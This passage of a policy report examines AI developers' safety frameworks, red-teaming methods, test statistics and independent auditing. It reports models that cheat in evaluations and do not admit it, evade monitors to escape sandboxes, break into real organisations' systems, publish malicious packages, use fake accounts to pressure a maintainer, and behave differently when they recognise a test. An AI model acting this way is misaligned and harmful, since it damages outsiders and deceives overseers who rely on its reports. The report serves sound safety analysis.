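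All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison allow for revision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes and company leadership approves them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

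### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This promise did not depend on what other companies did, and it remained in the policy through several revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

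Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional promise. Anthropic divided its old commitments into plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic does still promise to delay a model in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research:

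- Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until it matches their protection.

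If Anthropic finishes a highly capable model while one rival is two months behind and has weak safeguards, neither promise applies, because Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. People who worry about an AI race consider this situation the most likely. Even in the other situations, Anthropic would need good evidence about models that its competitors keep secret.

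After readers asked about this, Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two promises do not cover. This is a statement of intent, and Anthropic would be free to pause without it.

#### Anthropic's reason and its critics' answer

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not happened when it rewrote the policy, but it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

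In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Its signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. The Center for AI Safety also signed, as it announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

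It is fair to say that Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but less fair to say that it did so quietly, because it announced the rewrite on its website and explained its thinking (Anthropic, 2026). The better objection is that competition was already obvious in 2023, so a company that meant to pause only if its rivals did could have written that then. Some people who trusted, funded or joined Anthropic may have relied on the stricter wording. A promise to stop also matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed the promise for that case.

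Anthropic's argument still has some merit. If its leaders had come to believe that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous, they would probably have abandoned the old promise when the time came to keep it, and it is better for the public to know that beforehand. But under this defence the policy is a forecast of what Anthropic will want to do, and outsiders can't hold a company to a forecast as they can to a promise.

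#### What else changed

The pause was not the only part to move. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of revisions on its website, and together with the changelog in the policy it shows changes in both directions:

- In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It had just finished one round three days late, and said that a rushed schedule made for worse tests. It also replaced tests it had specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds.
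- In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard it calls ASL-3, so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.
- In February 2026 it introduced Risk Reports, in which it must state the absolute level of risk even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.
- In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review.
- In July 2026 it began to require itself to disclose each redaction in a public report, but it also reduced the number of staff who must see a completely unredacted one. The new minimum is 200 employees.

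Overall, Anthropic has become more willing to explain its actions but less willing to say in advance what it will do. In Bovens's terms, this strengthens its duty to give an account but leaves others with a weaker standard for judging that account.

### OpenAI and the riskier rival

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing a "high risk" one if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. The change is smaller than these labels suggest, because OpenAI used to grade the risk that remained after safeguards and now grades what the model can do before safeguards are applied. A model with a dangerous ability and good safeguards might have passed under both frameworks.

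The more important change allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering them, and keep them stronger than the other developer's.

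OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model would already have raised the danger, so its own safeguards could do less to reduce it. For example, if a competitor's model helps novices with nerve agents and blocks only half of their requests, while OpenAI's blocks 99 in 100, a determined poisoner will use the competitor's model. OpenAI's stricter filter would then mostly inconvenience honest chemists.

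OpenAI could then block 60 in 100 and still be the more careful of the two. A third company with a similar clause could then weaken its safeguards too. Each could say, perhaps correctly, that its own change added little risk, and the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, and having to acknowledge the change publicly would at least alert people to it, but OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen.

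AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer and better organised, but objected that OpenAI did not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without knowing how strong the safeguards had to be, it is also hard to tell how far OpenAI has lowered them under this clause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework covers only dangers the company can name and measure in advance, and that OpenAI expects ordinary layers of protection to be enough even for very capable models.

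Political persuasion was one of the dangers OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025. The company said it would address persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. It has since covered manipulation again in a section of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws in California and Europe. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

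### Anthropic's research threshold

An important test of Anthropic's framework began on 10 November 2026, when the company told investors in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had warned in an earlier amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

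Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which Anthropic says it has met, is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research.

Anthropic uses an example to define progress that is twice as fast. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the effective scale of their models grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, two years of growth fit into one, and effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the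 fastest pace it had previously sustained without such help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic had adjusted this definition four months earlier, in July 2026, to exclude cases where AI tools only keep progress from slowing. If progress would have slowed by half without the tools but stayed steady with them, the tools doubled its rate, but this no longer meets the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that a steady pace is no sign of the runaway improvement it is worried about. The distinction is reasonable, but it also made the threshold harder to meet just as the company was approaching it.

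Anthropic based its November determination on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models have done. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it says that this model does not appear to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and acting on a forecast has an advantage because a speed-up shows in test scores only after the research behind it is over. But Zinner points out that Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

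#### What the policy required next

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. It brought into play a list of things that Anthropic had said it would do:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by staff or by models;
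- assess its models' tendencies systematically, partly by examining their internal workings and partly by red-teaming its own assessment methods;
- get its internal red team to the point where it finds more ways past the safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty together;
- report on all of this, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Anthropic set itself a red-teaming goal and, by its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, met it on 6 October, almost three months early. The company built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

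Under the recommendations for the industry at the same threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic's own list mostly commits it to working on these problems, whereas the recommendations would require it to have solved them. A company could therefore finish every item on its list and still be unable to show that its models were safe.

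It is also unclear how some of the policy's other rules apply. The strict requirement for outside review applies to reports on models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any existing model has. This may make little difference in practice, since the list above includes an outside review anyway. The promise to delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead covers models it will build "imminently", so it could already apply, but only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

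In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies. On 2 December, its policy page still listed version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, so its own timetable requires the next one by the end of February 2027.

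## How does red-teaming work, and what can it show?

Red-teaming comes from military war games, in which some players acted as the enemy and looked for ways to defeat a plan before a real enemy did. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and companies now pay them to break into a network as a criminal would and explain how they got in. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. By then, the first seven companies had promised the White House that they would red-team their new models.

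A successful attack is harder to define for a language model than for a computer network, which an intruder either gets into or doesn't. A model can refuse a request nine times and grant it the tenth, and chemists may disagree about whether that answer would help anyone make a weapon.

### From the threat to the report

Testers first define the threat by deciding who the attacker is, what they want and what would count as success. Microsoft's red team describes threats with a written scheme, which its members explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The team tries to imitate real attacks on whole products, which a test of the model alone can miss. For example, a model may refuse every dangerous question, but an office assistant built on it may still leak a customer's files because of how the assistant connects the model to them.

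The testers and the developer then agree on which version of the model the testers can access, for how long, and whether its safeguards will be on. Computing power matters too, especially for agents, which are models that work through long tasks using software tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing power changed how capable agents appeared to be. A tester who stops a run early to save money may therefore underestimate what a well-funded criminal could do with the model.

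The threat also determines whom to recruit. A virologist can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work, and a security engineer can tell whether code would do damage, but neither could do the other's job well.

Testers probe a chatbot by sending it requests, reading the replies and changing their approach. With an agent, they provide a task and some tools, and may then let it work alone for hours. In a common hacking exercise, the agent has to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, on a simulated network. The rules specify which parts of the network it may attack.

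Someone then has to judge what the model did, which can be the hardest step. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes how the institute measured whether models broke the rules of its hacking exercises. A second language model read the full record of each run and marked any cheating. AISI revised this automated judge several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cases people had found by hand to estimate how much cheating it missed. Because it still misses some, AISI treats its counts as minimums.

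Every model in that study tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines that were not part of the exercise. When AISI asked whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A tester who relied on a model's own account would have missed much of the cheating. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so AISI staff read transcripts before publishing capability results.

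After the judging, the developer tries to fix what the testers found. It can retrain the model, adjust its classifiers, limit who gets access, or hold the model back. A stricter classifier will usually also block more honest users, such as chemistry students, so the developer has to decide how many of them it is willing to block for each poisoner it stops.

Engineers should retest with both old and new attacks, because the fix may have taught the model to recognise only the original wording, leaving it open to slight variations. They also need to check that ordinary requests still get useful answers.

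Finally, the developer reports the results, usually in its system card. A statement that "red-teamers found no serious problems" is almost useless unless the developer also gives the number of testers and attempts, the version they tested, the state of its safeguards and the definition of a serious problem. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* comes from a research centre that has begun to compare how far outsiders can verify system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

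### Experts, crowds and programs

Experts can find dangers that take specialist knowledge to recognise, but they are few and expensive, and people with the same training may overlook the same things. A more varied crowd, such as visitors to a conference like DEF CON, will try languages, jokes and everyday problems that a security team might not think of, so they are good at finding common failures such as bias or invented facts. But a developer can't responsibly ask the general public to collect working instructions for a nerve agent, and most people couldn't tell whether the instructions worked.

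Bug bounties select for more skilled testers by paying for results. But an unclaimed prize is hard to interpret, because the developer may not know how much effort went into the search. The safeguard may be strong, or the prize may have been too small to attract skilled testers.

Automated red-teaming uses programs, often other language models, to generate and vary attacks. It can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat them exactly after a fix. Its results depend on the automated judge, and it may search only for the kinds of attack its designers had in mind. Even so, automated attacks are no longer crude. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces attacks that get past even the best-defended systems, and Anthropic says its automated system has outperformed its bug bounties. It probably makes most sense for experts to choose which dangers to test for and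 judge the hard cases, and for programs to do most of the searching.

### What recent exercises found

AISI can compare models across developers and over time. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI measured how long its red team needed to find a "universal jailbreak", meaning a general way past a model's safety rules rather than a trick that works on one question. From one generation of models to the next, that time rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The safeguards had clearly improved, but the red team still got past those of every system it tested, and a determined criminal group could easily put in a few hours of skilled work.

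A red-teaming result can leave important questions open, as Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows. Fable 5 is the public version of a model whose less restricted version, Mythos 5, is available only to vetted partners. Improve the News' digest *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* reports that outside testers and bug hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but that AISI had made progress towards one in its initial testing period. The trade publication CyberScoop pointed out that Anthropic had not specified whether testers found partial jailbreaks. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

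Three months later Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company had adjusted the safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. The company also reports that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, whereas the June claim was about universal jailbreaks. Readers cannot tell from these claims alone whether the later one sets a higher or lower bar.

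AISI also tests whether a second AI system can catch a model that misbehaves. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on AISI's tests of several recent models, including an experiment that asked them to break out of a simulated sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

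The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% (0.36 × 0.45). The 16% describes how often the model escaped unnoticed when researchers asked it to, and the 45% describes how often a model that never refused would do so. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

### What a clean result is worth

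When testers send a model n random requests and find no failures, they can calculate how high its failure rate might still be. If the model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean result. For large n, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

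| Clean random trials | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even 3,000 clean trials are compatible with 1,000 failures in a million uses, a rate of 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but if it were 0.1% or more, 3,000 trials would all be clean at most one time in twenty. A single failure in those trials would raise the upper bound on the rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

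The table shows why Kaur concludes that no benchmark of feasible size can rule out very rare harms. A thousand rude answers in a million might be tolerable, but even one usable recipe for a toxin in a million may be too many. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take three million trials without a failure, and someone would have to judge each trial correctly.

Judging errors weaken the result further. If an automated judge detects only 80% of failures, the bound after 3,000 trials with no detected failures rises from 0.1% to 0.125% (0.1% ÷ 0.8). The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of the same question provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials, and a test in English reveals little about how the model behaves in Swahili.

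#### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The rule of three applies to users who encounter failures by accident, whereas attackers look for them. Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts is more likely to succeed with more attempts. If a safeguard fails at random 0.1% of the time, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000.

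Real attackers learn from failed attempts. Suppose only one request in ten million gets past a safeguard. A random test of 3,000 requests has about a 0.03% chance of including one that works. An attacker who studies the refusals and adjusts their requests towards whatever gets a better response may find one in an afternoon and then reuse it. The safeguard then fails nearly 100% of the time for that attacker and, if they post the request online, for everyone who copies it, until the developer notices.

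The time AISI's team needed to find a jailbreak is more informative about misuse than an average failure rate because it measures the effort an attacker would need, although a different attacker might be quicker. Real attackers can also put in more effort than testers. Fable 5 had 1,000 hours of outside testing, but 10,000 curious people who each spent an hour on a new model in its first week would put in ten times as much.

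A red team can prove that a flaw exists with a single success that others can repeat, but it cannot prove that there are no flaws. An unsuccessful search is still evidence that there are none, and that evidence is stronger when the searchers were skilled, had plenty of time and had at least as much access as a real attacker would. If a developer reports finding nothing but omits those details, readers cannot judge how good the search was.

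### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and their colleagues surveyed AI red-teaming in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and found no agreement on what the term meant, what the exercises should cover or how they should fit into regulation. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They still thought it could be useful when companies did it in private, and they offered a bank of questions to help teams plan exercises and report on them.

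Practitioners have accepted much of this criticism. Microsoft's red team grants that some scepticism is healthy and that many questions about method are still open. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* instead blames testers for focusing narrowly on technical weaknesses in models and neglecting decades of experience in computer security.

Governments have also begun to agree on method. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of public testing institutes, with members from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. But guidance for public institutes does not oblige a company to define a jailbreak the same way its rivals do, or even to keep the definition from its own previous system card. The dispute over Fable 5 would have been much easier to settle if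 Anthropic and the hacker had used the same definition.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

Some tests have caused the kind of harm they were meant to prevent. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

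Anthropic later explained how this happened. One outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The instructions also did not state which systems the models were allowed to attack. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave a model plenty of time to stray beyond the exercise.

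In the case that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. Its stopping was partly luck, since the model carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

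Anthropic didn't notice the fourth case for about seven months. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs with internet access. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan marked 9.2 million of these for Claude to read more closely, and the wider search found no further cases as serious. A developer can therefore have evidence of a serious failure in its own records for months without knowing it.

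AISI also had an incident with Mythos 5 in July. This time AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so that it would have the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The exercise was large enough to expose the problem, but too small for a clean result to have been reassuring. By the rule of three, even if all 43 runs had been clean, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 7%.

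These cases can be seen as failures of security around the tests that better isolation would have prevented. Anthropic believes this is true of its four cases. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered the design of the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

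But isolation does not explain why the models behaved this way, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved by permitted means, but it has since added one. It also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty these disclosures had created. AISI now tests for this behaviour too, and reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this sort in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

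### Models that recognise a test

Safer test environments tend to be less realistic, so a model may recognize that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, the results show only how it behaves when it identifies a situation as a test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that this undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that the problem will become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at hiding that they have recognized a test.

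Models now often recognize when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy institute IAPS, reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but revealed this in only 2.3% of interactions. In the December 2026 results, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

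A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. The 96% figure doesn't measure how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is thinner. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and linked awareness of a test to a particular choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed what the model did.

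A small experiment suggests that telling a model its behavior is being measured can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they tended to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment measured how agents behave. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it used a single artificial environment.

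Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During the PyPI break-in, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite good evidence that they were real. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence that the setting was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may behave well to impress an examiner, or badly because it assumes that nobody can get hurt.

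Improvements are hard to interpret when models can recognise a test. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every harmful case, the newer models had first stated, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they recognise the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

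Making tests more realistic might help, but it is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an AI agent in a sandbox and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who was operating it.

Another answer is to treat good and bad results differently. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied AISI's incident and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, since Mythos 5 was attacking real systems when it gave the excuse that it was only in a test. But if a model suspects a test in nearly every run and behaves perfectly, testers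 have learned little about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

### Risks that arise before the release test

Red-teaming a model only after it is finished is too late to catch some dangers. Two of the models involved in Anthropic's break-ins were an internal research model and an early version of a model still in development. Developers also use unreleased models for their own coding and research, where a model could do damage months before any customer sees it.

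OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are in a set test, so as part of its response it also monitors them during training and internal use and has AI agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Monitoring models during real work partly avoids the problem of test awareness because they are not being tested, although they may still suspect that they are.

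The monitors need red-teaming too. AISI has a team that attacks frontier developers' internal monitors to find out what they miss. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its break-ins, those that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because they were also misled by the model's claims about a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

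Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring as models become able to solve harder problems without writing down their working. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially now that risks are emerging during development. It sets out the technical practices and controls AISI considers most urgent and invites developers to help work them out. AISI hopes the results will later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to make any of them compulsory. For now, a developer can keep its promise to red-team every model before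 release and still decide for itself how closely to monitor that model in the months before.

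## Why is independent testing counted as an accountability measure?

Independent testing counts as an accountability measure because it might let outsiders check what a developer tells them. The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer knows more about its models and its own conduct than anyone else does.
2. It gains when its test results look good.
3. Outsiders cannot judge a claim that they have no way of checking.
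4. So somebody who does not share the developer's interest must check the claim before anyone can hold the developer to account.

This is broadly right, but every step has limits.

Only the developer has full records of how it trained a model, which tests it ran and why its managers approved the release, but it doesn't know everything that matters. A virologist may know more about what an attacker would need, and the people whom a system misjudges may know more about how it fails. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from face recognition. NIST tested commercial systems regularly for years without measuring how their errors differed between demographic groups. NIST had nothing to sell, so self-interest does not explain this omission. The finding that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men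 emerged only after outside researchers published an audit called Gender Shades. Outsiders are useful partly because they ask different questions, and that would be true even if every developer were honest.

A developer has mixed incentives when it tests its own model. Favorable results help it launch on time and win customers, but an accident could bring lawsuits, and engineers can't fix a fault that nobody reports to them. This conflict of interest probably affects what a company tells the public more than what its staff tell one another, but it exists inside the company too. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a deadline. It also cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify its own product.

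Outsiders can check some claims without help. For example, anyone with an account can try to make a public chatbot tell a racist joke. But this does not show them how the model behaved before engineers added its filters, or whether the company ran a test five times and reported the best score. A company's reputation for honesty is some guide, but it works slowly, and only if lies eventually come out.

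The conclusion goes a little too far, because a court can hold a company to account without an earlier audit by ordering it to hand over documents and questioning its staff. Journalists can sometimes do so using leaks. But this usually happens only after somebody has been hurt or an employee has risked a career. That is too late for a harm such as an engineered epidemic, so the case for checking beforehand is strongest for the severe risks that safety frameworks cover. The conclusion also depends on finding a tester who does not share the developer's interest.

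### How the idea entered policy

Brundage, Avin and colleagues made an early and detailed version of this argument in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). Dozens of AI companies had published ethics principles that nobody could enforce, and some of the lead authors worked at one of those companies, OpenAI. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", which are statements that are specific enough to be wrong and can be checked against evidence. "We delete conversations after 30 days" would qualify, but "we take privacy seriously" is too vague. They drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust the laws, engineering norms and institutions behind an aircraft maker rather than its publicity about safety.

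"Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims" contains ten recommendations, some of them about software and chips. The four about institutions cover third-party audits, red-team exercises, bounties for people who find bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of incident reports. In the paper, red-teaming is mainly a way for developers to find weaknesses they had not thought of. Outsiders might trust a company more for having a red team, but only if the team demonstrably does good work, which an auditor could assess. Auditing would therefore let outsiders rely on the evidence that red-teaming produces. The paper also warns that checking claims would not be enough unless governments and standards bodies brought developers' incentives into line with the public interest.

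Raji and colleagues worried about audits that would achieve nothing. Many of the laws then under discussion relied on audits that companies would commission and control themselves. The researchers compared 13 audit schemes from other fields, including organic food, financial accounts and nursing homes, looking at how each scheme chose what to audit, how independent its auditors were, what access they got, what professional standards they had to meet and what happened afterwards. They concluded that if a company picks and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor may examine and has to do little about the findings, the audit may be no different in practice from the company auditing itself.

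The argument reached the US government through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy. In April 2023 it asked the public how to make AI companies accountable, and it received more than 1,400 comments. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, set out the agency's conclusions and described accountability as a chain with three links:

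- information, which includes documents, disclosures and access to the system;
- independent evaluation of that information and the system, including red-teaming and audits;
- consequences, which may come from regulators, courts or customers.

Evaluators need information to work from, and a regulator needs their findings before it can act with confidence. Goodman wrote, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable," and neither does a test whose results nobody acts on. This chain from disclosure to evaluation to regulatory action resembles Bovens's sequence of explanation, judgement and consequences, with the evaluator helping the forum to judge.

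The most demanding of the agency's eight recommendations was that federal agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk AI where needed, in some cases before release. Another was that the government should require sound AI practices from its contractors. The recommendations were not binding, and in March 2026 Werner added a note to *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* (2024) that the Trump administration had since taken a different direction. The White House Accord provides for independent evaluation, through its outside auditor, but not for consequences.

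### The 2026 plan for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, turned the general argument into a plan. The group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test frontier models. They know the practical obstacles well, although some of their employers could gain from greater demand for audits.

Independent testing is counted as an accountability measure partly because publication alone isn't enough. Publishing some details would help attackers, such as an exact account of how a filter recognises questions about poisons. Other details are trade secrets or customers' private data, and much of the rest means little to readers without specialist training. Published results also rarely reveal the precise test conditions or whether somebody softened a bad finding. Some dangerous models may never reach the public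 because the company uses them only internally.

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes a way around this problem that other industries already use. An auditor sees the restricted information, then either vouches for the company's claim or releases the information in anonymous or aggregated form. The public must then trust the auditor instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the auditor is more trustworthy.

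#### Why auditors would examine the whole company

Auditors may be right about the model they examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways in which it can happen:

- Auditors examine the best-known product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. Anthropic's break-ins, which included one by an unreleased research model, show why this matters.
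- The company changes something around the model after the audit, for example by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter.
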